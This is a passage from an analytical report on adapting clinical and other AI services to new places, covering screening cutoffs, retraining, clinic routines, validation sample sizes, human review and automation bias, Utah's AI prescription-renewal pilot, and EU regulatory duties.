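Many systems give each case a score and flag it if the score passes a cutoff. Moving the cutoff trades missed cases against false alarms, but it doesn't change how the system ranks cases, so the AUC stays the same. To choose a new cutoff, a clinic needs the scores and correct answers for some local patients, but no access to the model itself. A clinic can't adjust the cutoff of IDx-DR this way because the product returns only a category, not a score.

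Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, tried fitting eye-screening software to local conditions at a diabetes centre in north-east Germany. Staff photographed patients' eyes without drops to widen the pupils, and ophthalmologists then examined all 1,716 patients with drops. The software, RetCAD, gives each eye a score from 0 to 5. Its Dutch supplier, Thirona, counts a score above 2 as moderate disease or worse, a common level for referral. With that cutoff, the software caught only 70.4% of the patients who had photographs and needed a referral.

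The researchers first looked for a better cutoff with the Youden index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The cutoff with the highest J, and so the best by this measure, was 1.02. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity, even if a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. The researchers wanted to miss fewer cases than they would at 1.02, so they chose a cutoff of 0.1 by judgement. The patient numbers in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

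| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases caught, of 267 | False alarms, of 1,351 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (supplier's) | 70.4% | 93.9% | 188 | 83 |
| 1.02 (highest J) | 86.9% | 82.7% | 232 | 234 |
| 0.1 (researchers' choice) | 93.6% | 69.1% | 250 | 418 |

Going from 2 to 1.02 catches 44 more cases and adds 151 false alarms, or between three and four for each extra case. Going further, to 0.1, catches only 18 more cases and adds 184 false alarms, about ten for each extra case. A region with few eye specialists might reasonably stop at 1.02.

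Changing the cutoff can't help patients who have no photograph. Staff could not get one for 98 patients, and nearly half of these (46) needed a referral, compared with 17% of the patients who had photographs. If the 46 count as missed, sensitivity at the lowest cutoff falls from 93.6% to 79.9%. But if the clinic sends everyone it can't photograph to a specialist, it catches 296 of the 313 people who need one, or 95%. This rule finds more than twice as many additional cases as lowering the cutoff from 1.02 to 0.1.

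Referring every patient who gets no result sends more people to specialists when the product rejects more photographs. IDx-DR gave no result for a third of the same patients, mostly because it rejected their photographs. A clinic that referred all of them, along with everyone IDx-DR flagged, would send 900 of the 1,716 to a specialist. Under the same rule, it would send 766 with RetCAD at its lowest cutoff.

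Poschkamp and colleagues chose the new cutoffs and tested them on the same patients, which usually makes a cutoff look slightly better than it will be for future patients. The effect is probably small here, because they chose a single number and had 267 cases. A clinic with 20 cases could easily pick a cutoff that suits those 20 by luck. It is safer to choose the cutoff on one group of patients and test it on another.

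The 0.1 cutoff may also be sensitive to small shifts in scores. About two-thirds of eyes scored between 0 and 0.1, so if a new camera or a software update raised every score by 0.05, the clinic could refer many more healthy people.

### Retraining on local data

Changing the cutoff is not enough if the model ranks patients badly. RetCAD ranked the German patients well, with an AUC of 0.915, so its low sensitivity came mostly from the supplier's choice of cutoff. When the AUC falls in a new place, the supplier may have to continue training the model on local cases or build a new one from local cases alone. Both options require many more cases with known correct answers than changing the cutoff does.

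A liver-cancer model called LIRIC is an example of what retraining can achieve. It uses ordinary health records, such as diagnoses, blood results and medicines, to predict who will develop the main form of liver cancer within three years. Researchers from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, MIT and TriNetX, a company that runs a network of hospital records, published the results in *JHEP Reports* in 2026. TriNetX's *Your Clinical AI Works in the U.S* gives the main figures. Steve Kundrot, who wrote it, is the company's chief operating officer and co-wrote an earlier paper on the model, so he has an interest in showing that networks like TriNetX's are useful.

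When the model compared a person who would develop the cancer with one who wouldn't, it ranked about 7 in 100 pairs wrongly in the United States (AUC 0.93), 16 in 100 in five other countries (AUC 0.84) and 8 in 100 in those countries after retraining (AUC 0.92).

Tests within the United States did not predict the drop. In *LIRIC predicts Hepatocellular Carcinoma risk in the diverse U.S. population*, Jia, Gu and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.927 in external validation across American locations, and almost the same across racial groups. One of the model's 46 inputs is how often a person has contact with a clinic. Patterns of contact may be much more alike among American hospitals than between American hospitals and those in India or Brazil, where the same number of visits could indicate a different level of illness. The causes of liver disease also differ between regions.

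A model trained only on data from outside the United States had an AUC of 0.94, so the American data may have added nothing. Training such a model was possible because the researchers had 5,992 cases from the other countries. With only 60 cases, starting from the American model would probably have worked better.

Those cases came from 29 organisations, an average of about 207 each, and few hospitals could have retrained the model alone. TriNetX's network let the researchers train on records that stayed at each institution, but only because the company had first converted the records to common codes. A hospital also needs records from at least three years ago to learn who develops cancer within three years, and its patients and treatments may have changed since then.

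This retraining was only loosely local, because the data combine Brazil, Colombia, Georgia, India and Taiwan. If liver cancer was much more common in one country's records than in another's, a model could raise its score across all five by recognising the country, as the chest X-ray network did with hospitals. A hospital in São Paulo, for example, would still need a result for its own patients.

Even if retraining restores the AUC, the model may still not be useful. At the American cutoff the researchers considered for screening, LIRIC caught 48% of future cases with 97% specificity. Only 1.4% of the people it flagged would develop the cancer, so doctors would have to screen about 70 people to find one case. The retrained model would need its own cutoff, which would depend on how common the disease is locally and what screening costs there.

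Retraining can also fail or do harm. For the sepsis models in Auto-MD-bench, adding 500 patients from the new hospital recovered only a small part of the lost performance. A model can also learn local mistakes. If doctors in a district rarely diagnose liver cancer in people who live far from a hospital, the records will list those people as healthy, and the model will learn to give them low scores. A test on the same records would make the model look accurate. Training on a small local dataset can also make a model worse at recognising rare conditions, and the local test may contain no cases of them.

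### Changing the routine in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, kept the model behind its AI tool but changed almost everything around it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, and its first large test. AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during a visit and returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern or red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it. This makes AI Consult an assistive tool, but an autonomous service would face the same problems Penda did.

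The tool used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, with instructions from Penda that included Kenyan guidelines, facts about its clinics and examples of each colour of alert. At first the tool raised too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them would have meant clinicians writing far longer notes than they were used to, so Penda reworded the instructions to raise the cutoff for a red alert. Penda also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics could not do.

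Timing also mattered. Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record. In working clinics, the tool slowed down when it received many requests at once, and engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds. Poor internet connections had similarly slowed Google's eye screening in Thailand. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, which was too late for an alert to help, so coaches persuaded them to write during the visit.

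In January 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. During the first month, clinicians got training but little further encouragement. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing clinicians the alerts had made hardly any difference.

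Penda then appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, offered individual coaching and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits also found a larger benefit in the later period.

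| Reduction in errors, compared with clinicians without the tool | First month | After active support began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Support for staff probably helped, given how little they had acted on the alerts before, but the study can't show by how much. The coaching was not randomly assigned, Penda also improved the software during the first month, and clinicians had more practice by the second. The confidence intervals for treatment errors also overlap, at −3.0% to 11.1% in the first month and 6.8% to 18.3% afterwards. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

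About a week after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could be due to chance, and most patients did not answer the follow-up call.

### A second trial at the same clinics

A more rigorous trial at Penda measured what happened to patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

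Reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. A panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe. Yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%.

Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to measure its effect in routine care. Stronger encouragement might have produced a larger benefit, but it could also have led clinicians to follow the unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) found that clinicians followed the tool's harmful and helpful advice unevenly, and called for local guardrails. Raising the share of alerts that staff follow is therefore a poor goal unless someone also checks the alerts.

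The trial doesn't rule out a benefit to patients. Treatment failure was rarer than the researchers had expected, and the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended. In that study, clinicians with the tool had come to trigger fewer red alerts even on their first attempt, so some clinicians in the trial's group without the tool may already have learned from it.

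Penda is also an unusual deployer because it had its own technical and quality teams and could track more than 8,000 model outputs a day. A rural public clinic might gain more from the tool because its standard of care starts lower, or gain less because nobody there can fix the timing of the alerts.

### Why AI tutors are hard to compare

Schools also have to decide how to fit a service into the day, and it can be hard to tell which routine works. In a made-up example, teachers at a primary school lead pupils in using an AI tutor, and maths scores rise by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. At a college in the same example, students use a different tutor on their own, and their final grades fall by 0.2 standard deviations.

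Tutors may work when teachers lead the sessions, but these two results can't establish this because the product and the students' ages differed along with the teacher's role.

The two results also measure different things. A maths test and a final grade reward different work, and grades depend partly on the instructor. The units differ too. A gain of five marks is 0.5 standard deviations where the standard deviation is ten marks, and 0.25 where it is twenty. Each result also depends on what the tutor is compared with, since it is harder to outperform a good learning site without AI than no extra help.

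Results are especially hard to interpret if pupils seldom use the tutor. If one pupil in ten used it and gained 0.2 standard deviations, the average would rise by only 0.02, which a trial could easily miss. The tutor might work well even though the classroom routine got few pupils to use it. To separate the effect of the tutor from that of the routine, researchers would have to give the same tutor to similar classes, have teachers lead its use in some, let pupils use it alone in others, and set everyone the same exam.

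### How many local cases are enough?

Anyone who changes a service for one place needs to check the changed version there. Suppose a supplier reports a sensitivity of 87% and a clinic wants its own estimate. With n true cases, the 95% margin of error, m, is roughly:

m = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

where s is the sensitivity. Solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / m²

For a margin of error of five percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.87 × 0.13 / 0.05² ≈ 174. All 174 people must have the disease, so the clinic has to test many more.

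| Margin of error | True cases needed | People to test if 10% have the disease | People to test if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 483 | 4,830 | 24,150 |
| ±5 points | 174 | 1,740 | 8,700 |
| ±10 points | 44 | 440 | 2,200 |

A clinic that screens 500 people with diabetes a year, 10% of whom need a referral, would take about three and a half years to collect 174 cases. The supplier would probably have updated the software by then. An expert also has to examine people the system cleared, because the missed cases are among them. 174 cases would give only a rough idea of how well the system works for any smaller group, such as people over 75.

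A small clinic can still detect a large drop in a system's sensitivity, such as one caused by a broken camera connection or an unsuitable cutoff, but it will usually miss a modest decline. Suppose the clinic collects 30 true cases and decides to stop using the system if the system misses eight or more. If the true sensitivity is 87%, the clinic has only about a 3% chance of stopping by mistake. If sensitivity has fallen to 60%, the clinic has a 96% chance of noticing, but if it has fallen to 80%, the chance is only 24%.

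### One model everywhere or many local ones?

Joseph Futoma and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* that a medical model can be useful at one hospital even if it fails elsewhere. It may help there because it has learned how that hospital works. They think developers should ask when, how and why a model works, rather than require it to work everywhere.

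This is a sensible standard for a hospital that builds a model for itself, but such a model depends on how the hospital works, which can change. If doctors start ordering blood tests earlier or the laboratory buys a new machine, the model may stop working even in the hospital where it was built. That makes the recurring local validation that Youssef and colleagues propose more important, because last year's good result may no longer hold. The hospital can check the model regularly without adjusting it each time. Poschkamp and colleagues recommend setting the cutoff once, on a representative sample, rather than changing it continually during routine use.

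The main argument for using a single model is that clinics can pool their evidence about it. Suppose 50 clinics run the same version, and each has 200 cases without a serious failure. By the rule of three, these 10,000 cases suggest a failure rate below about 0.03%, as long as the clinics are similar enough to combine. If each clinic runs its own retrained version, each version has only 200 cases, and the limit is 1.5%. The local versions may well be more accurate on average, but 200 cases are too few to show that any of them fails as rarely as the shared model.

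Each update adds more testing. If the supplier updates all 50 versions four times a year and wants 174 true cases to test each one, it needs 34,800 cases a year. With a single version it needs only 696, but those would measure only average performance and could miss a clinic where the system does badly. Waymo partly avoids this problem by putting its adjustments for new cities into the software that its whole fleet uses.

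Requiring every site to produce its own precise estimate could also keep the service out of the places that need it most. A large hospital can pay experts to grade a few thousand photographs, but a rural clinic may want the software because it has no eye specialist. Neighbouring clinics with the same camera and referral rules could share the work. Five clinics with 35 cases each would have enough for a joint estimate to within five points, and each could use its own 35 for a crude check that the software was working.

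The three kinds of local design require different amounts of new testing. If the supplier has kept the scores from earlier sites, it can calculate how a new cutoff would have performed at each one without taking new photographs. Retraining changes the scores, so the supplier has to run the new model on all the old cases and check for new mistakes. It therefore makes sense to adjust the routine and the cutoff first, and to retrain only when the model ranks local cases badly, as LIRIC did outside the United States.

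## Does human supervision make wider use safe?

A clinic's own tests are usually too small to rule out rare errors, so suppliers often have people check the service's work when it enters a new place. The added safety depends on how many mistakes the checkers notice, and they may notice fewer in a place where the service makes more. In experiments, doctors who saw a wrong answer from a computer often accepted it. Good results under supervision are also weak evidence that a service would be safe without it, a problem that affects Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals throughout.

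### Who steps in, and when

| | Who acts | When | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision | A person who watches or approves each action | Before the action takes effect | Any error that the person notices |
| Remote assistance | A person elsewhere who answers the service's questions | During the task, when the service asks | Errors in situations that the service flags as doubtful |
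| Later audit | A reviewer who checks finished cases, often only a sample | Hours to months afterwards | Repeats of the error, and sometimes its consequences |

The physician who watched AMIE's conversations in Boston supervised it directly. Remote assistance leaves the service in control and works only if the service requests help, which a car's software won't do if it mistakes deep water for a wet road.

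An audit after the fact cannot prevent an error, but it can sometimes limit the harm. A doctor who reviews a prescription renewal the same evening may be able to phone the patient before the first dose. However, an audit cannot undo the danger after a self-driving car has passed a stopped school bus.

### The errors that remain

Suppose a service gets a share e of its cases wrong. People review a share r of the cases before the result takes effect, and they catch a share c of the errors in those cases. The share of cases that still end in an error is:

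residual error = e × (1 − r × c)

In an invented example, a service makes errors in 4% of cases in its original region. Doctors review every case and catch 70% of the errors, so errors reach patients in 0.04 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.2% of cases. The service then moves to a region where it makes errors in 8% of cases. Reviewers there have less time and catch only 50% of the errors, so errors reach patients in 0.08 × (1 − 0.5) = 4% of cases, the same rate as in the original region without review. The service's error rate has doubled, but the rate of errors reaching patients has more than tripled.

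The formula assumes that errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed cases. A service can remove more errors by sending its hardest cases to a person. If it refers 5% of cases and these contain 60% of its errors, reviewers who catch 70% of those errors remove 42% of the total. Reviewing a random 5% of cases would remove only 3.5%. But the service has to recognise which cases are hard, and it may be worse at this in an unfamiliar place.

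The formula also assumes that reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one. If they make a share h of the correct results they review wrong, they add r × h × (1 − e) to the error rate. In the home example, they would add as many errors as they remove once h reached about 2.9%. A needless query about a prescription usually does less harm than a missed drug interaction, but overriding a correct decision on a road can be dangerous. A supplier should therefore count the errors reviewers introduce separately from those they miss.

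### A wrong answer in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

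The car had already acted correctly, but a person then gave it a wrong answer that undid this. That human error was different from the software fault that Waymo had addressed in its November update.

The investigators have not explained why the assistant answered "No". Local knowledge would probably not have helped, because the question was about what the cameras showed and not about Texas law. A different procedure might have prevented the mistake. The wrong "no" put children at risk, which is worse than the short wait a wrong "yes" would have caused. Waymo could therefore require two people to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car stopped for as long as its own sensors detect flashing red lights. Either rule would sometimes make a car wait behind a bus unnecessarily.

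### Reviewers who trust the computer

People sometimes accept a computer's wrong answer on a case they would have got right alone, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists for it. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

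| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If c were between 20% and 46%, as it was here, full review of a service with a 4% error rate would leave 2.2% to 3.2% of cases wrong. The comparison is rough. Neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart, so the radiologists might have got some of these images wrong even without a suggestion. On the other hand, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and a reviewer who meets one error in 25 cases may be less alert than these radiologists were.

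In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to identify the cause of acute breathing failure in written patient cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Images showing what the biased models had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. A model with such an age bias could do little harm in a young population and then mislead the clinicians reviewing its predictions in an older one.

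Training may not stop supervisors from accepting an AI's errors either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. The doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others.

No real patient depended on these answers, which may have made the doctors less careful than usual. They also had no queue of patients to hurry them.

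### Utah's plan to withdraw the reviewers

Doctronic's pilot in Utah is a rare public example of a plan to reduce supervision in steps. The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the terms. The state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules, but patients keep their right to sue. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

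The service can renew only existing prescriptions for listed drugs. Patients have to answer the chatbot's questions and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. If the pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
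|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, after they have gone |

The largest change comes between stages one and two, even though doctors read every case in both. Stage one is direct supervision and stage two is an audit, so r in the formula falls from 1 to zero, except in cases the system refers to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker second stage, in which the company would check only 10% of cases.

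### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the contract only after the service had opened. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without it may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

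The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. They concluded that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also invited the board, which is only advisory, to examine the data with them.

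This is a good answer for stage one. But if stage one is safe because of the doctors' review, its safety can't be a reason to stop the review. The board's objection applies mainly to stages two and three, for which the state needs evidence about the AI system's own decisions.

### Five months of results

The state published some evidence of this kind in May. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describe the five-month data sheet, which compares the system's recommendations with doctors' judgements. This table shows the data sheet's percentages as counts per 1,000 requests, although the actual sample was small.

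| Per 1,000 requests | |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted the renewal | 22 |
| System referred the patient to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Doctor considered it overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The 91% is the better measure because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also checked the 655 renewals that the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some of them.

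The system was not always wrong when a doctor disagreed with it. The first doctors had asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, and in most of these cases the second doctor thought the request unnecessary. According to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the disagreements reported in the first months as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most.

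The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that agreement is not the same as safety, and asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems or causes medication errors. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the chatbot had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the doctor and the system could agree and both be wrong. For errors like this, c may be close to zero however careful the doctor is.

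### What 250 reviews can show

If doctors find no serious error among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or about 1.2%, by the rule of three. At that rate, about 12 of the next 1,000 patients would get a seriously wrong renewal before any doctor had read it. If doctors found no serious error in this second stage either, the upper limit would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%.

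These limits assume that doctors catch every serious error. If they catch only a share c of them, the limit for the first stage becomes 3/(250 × c), which is 2.4% when they catch half.

The quota also includes few patients for any one kind of medicine. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients is little more than one per drug. If 30 of the patients took blood thinners and none of them had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors for that group could still be as high as about 10%. The contract requires only 250 patients in total, although Medical Economics (2026) reported the quota as 250 for each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test.

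### Should the system see the health record?

Access to the patient's health record could help both the system and its reviewers find information the patient forgot. The pharmacy database lists the medicines a patient has received, while a health record may also show failing kidneys, a pregnancy, or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether to require this access.

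The memorandum notes that many ordinary renewals happen without this information. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval, and telehealth doctors often have no earlier records. But it concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors meet the patient in person, and that records matter most for long-term illnesses, which Doctronic's patients have.

The office decided that Doctronic should recommend that patients share their record or accept a free telehealth appointment, and should note why patients declined. It also considered making no change, or allowing renewals only for patients who took one of these steps. It decided against the strict rule partly because 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and the rule might shut many of them out.

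The office also makes a weak argument that the record would add little because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests. Yet it notes that kidney function matters for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring recent test results for blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone. The office also relies on doctors' review of every renewal in stage one, but that protection is temporary.

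The memorandum proposes removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and tightening the rules for several other drugs. It also proposes deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that denied liability for malpractice. The state's slides to the board later listed the removal of one drug, stronger record requirements and clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

### Where the pilot stands

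Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in stage one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state had started an independent review of the data and formed a joint working group with the board. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. The contract's first 12 months, counted from the signatures, ended later that month, and the contract can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

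Utah has approved other services with the same kind of staged release. Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other treatments applied to the skin. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they review prescriptions daily after the system has issued them, and then they check a weekly sample. Even if doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be up to about 3%. The smaller quota is defensible because a badly chosen acne cream usually does less harm than a badly chosen heart drug. But Nolla's patients may never have used the treatment before, whereas a doctor has already prescribed every drug that Doctronic renews.

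### From supervised results to unsupervised use

Suppose 1.2% of a service's supervised cases end in an error. The service may be wrong in 4% of cases while reviewers catch 70% of the errors, or it may be wrong in 1.2% while reviewers catch none. Patients' outcomes under supervision are the same either way, but removing the reviewers would raise the error rate to 4% in the first situation and leave it at 1.2% in the second.

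A log of disagreements can distinguish these two situations, because reviewers correct 2.8% of all cases in the first and none in the second. Such logs are especially useful for prescriptions, because the system finishes its recommendation before the doctor reads it, and the log records exactly what the system would have issued. With a test car, by contrast, engineers can only simulate what the car would have done if a specialist had not taken the wheel.

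But the log contains only the errors that reviewers noticed. To estimate the service's error rate, the supplier has to divide the share of corrected cases by c, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If 2.8% of cases are corrected and the supplier assumes c is 70%, it will estimate an error rate of 4%, but the actual rate is 8% if reviewers catch only 35% of errors.

One way to measure c is to slip recommendations that are known to be wrong into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. Another is to have two reviewers check the same cases separately. If the first finds a errors, the second finds b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is:

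total errors ≈ a × b / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in 1,000 renewals, a second finds 25, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so probably catches about half of all errors. If 25 is about half, the total is about 50. Together the two found 35, so they both missed about 15. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as they would if they read the same incomplete interview. Utah's published percentages don't allow this calculation because they include second opinions only on disputed renewals.

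The service may also change once humans supervise it less. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more of the patients it now refers. Doctors have already judged some of those referrals unnecessary, which supports the change. But the 91% agreement rate comes from patients whom the more cautious version approved, and the newly approved patients would be more borderline.

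Audits can catch problems that appear later, but slowly. In another invented example, the system issues 1,000 renewals a month, 1% of them contain the same kind of error, and doctors review a random 5%. Even if the doctors recognise every error they see, there is a 22% chance that they see none in the first three months. By then, about 30 patients will have received a wrong renewal.

### When there are too few reviewers

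Reviewing takes doctors' time, and the places that could gain most from an autonomous service are often short of doctors. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a report that all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. According to the state's memorandum, new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, and researchers link missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

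An invented example shows when requiring review could do more harm than good. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a prescription renewal, and 1% of those who don't get one come to serious harm. The service alone makes a seriously harmful error in 0.4% of cases, and a reviewer reduces this to 0.12%. Without review, about four patients are harmed. If doctors have time for only 600 requests and the other 400 patients go without, about 0.7 patients are harmed by errors and four by not getting a renewal, for a total of nearly five. In this example, requiring review is safer only if doctors can handle more than about 68% of requests.

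The balance shifts toward review if the service does worse in a new region. If its harmful error rate there is 0.8% and reviewers catch half of the errors, review is safer once doctors can handle more than a third of requests. A supplier can't rely on the access argument without knowing how often its service fails in that region.

Physician groups reply that review does more than catch errors. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can reveal a worsening illness. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight. Review may matter most for patients with no regular doctor, who most need easier access but may have nobody else to notice a bad renewal.

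A doctor with a Utah licence can approve renewals from anywhere, so a shortage of rural doctors need not mean a shortage of reviewers. It is also unclear how much access the service adds. The 125,000 deaths include people who missed medication for any reason, including cost, and people who have never seen a doctor have no prescription to renew. The state planned to measure the effects on access and whether patients keep taking their medicines, but three months into the pilot it had no robust evidence of benefits.

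Where reviewers are scarce, they can focus on the patients a mistake would hurt most. The memorandum's proposed rules for blood thinners work this way. Patients would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any warning sign would send them to a doctor. They would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have a review twice a year after that. Patients on many of the other listed drugs would have no such extra checks.

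## What must suppliers prove before they expand?

Under most rules, a supplier can open its service in another town or clinic without proving anything new. The rules usually require new evidence when the service changes or goes beyond its stated scope, which the supplier writes. Driverless taxis are the main exception, because their scope often includes a map of where they can operate. Other services depend heavily on monitoring after release, which can take months to reveal a fall in accuracy.

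| Rules | Does a new place or population trigger a new check? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only if the intended purpose changes or the system changes substantially | The supplier or an outside body, depending on the use |
| NIST framework | No | Nobody, as it is voluntary |
| US medical devices | Only if it falls outside the intended use | The FDA |
| Driverless taxis in California | Yes, for a new area | Two state agencies |
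| Driverless taxis in the UK | Yes, for a new licensing area | The government and the local taxi licensing authority |
| Cars under UN regulations | Not usually | A national approval authority |

### Europe's rules on data and accuracy

The EU's AI Act deals with new settings mainly through its rules on data. *Article 10* requires the data behind a high-risk system to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the supplier intends it to run. *Article 42* makes this easier to prove, because the law presumes that a system meets the requirement if its supplier trained and tested it on data from that setting.

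The duty applies only as far as the intended purpose requires, so the way a supplier words that purpose affects how much data it needs. A company that offers eye screening for "adults with diabetes" needs data that reflect many kinds of patients and clinics, but it can move from Berlin to Lisbon without changing the purpose. A company that names only Berlin's clinics needs less data at first, but would probably need a new assessment for Lisbon because, according to the Commission's *Recital 128*, a system whose intended purpose changes counts as a new system.

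The Commission's *Article 43* also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes the supplier planned and documented in advance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, notes that applying a system in a new context could trigger new duties. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on what counts as substantial.

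For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as marking pupils' work or sorting job applications, suppliers assess their own systems. Medical devices follow the procedure in medical device law, which often involves an outside company known as a notified body.

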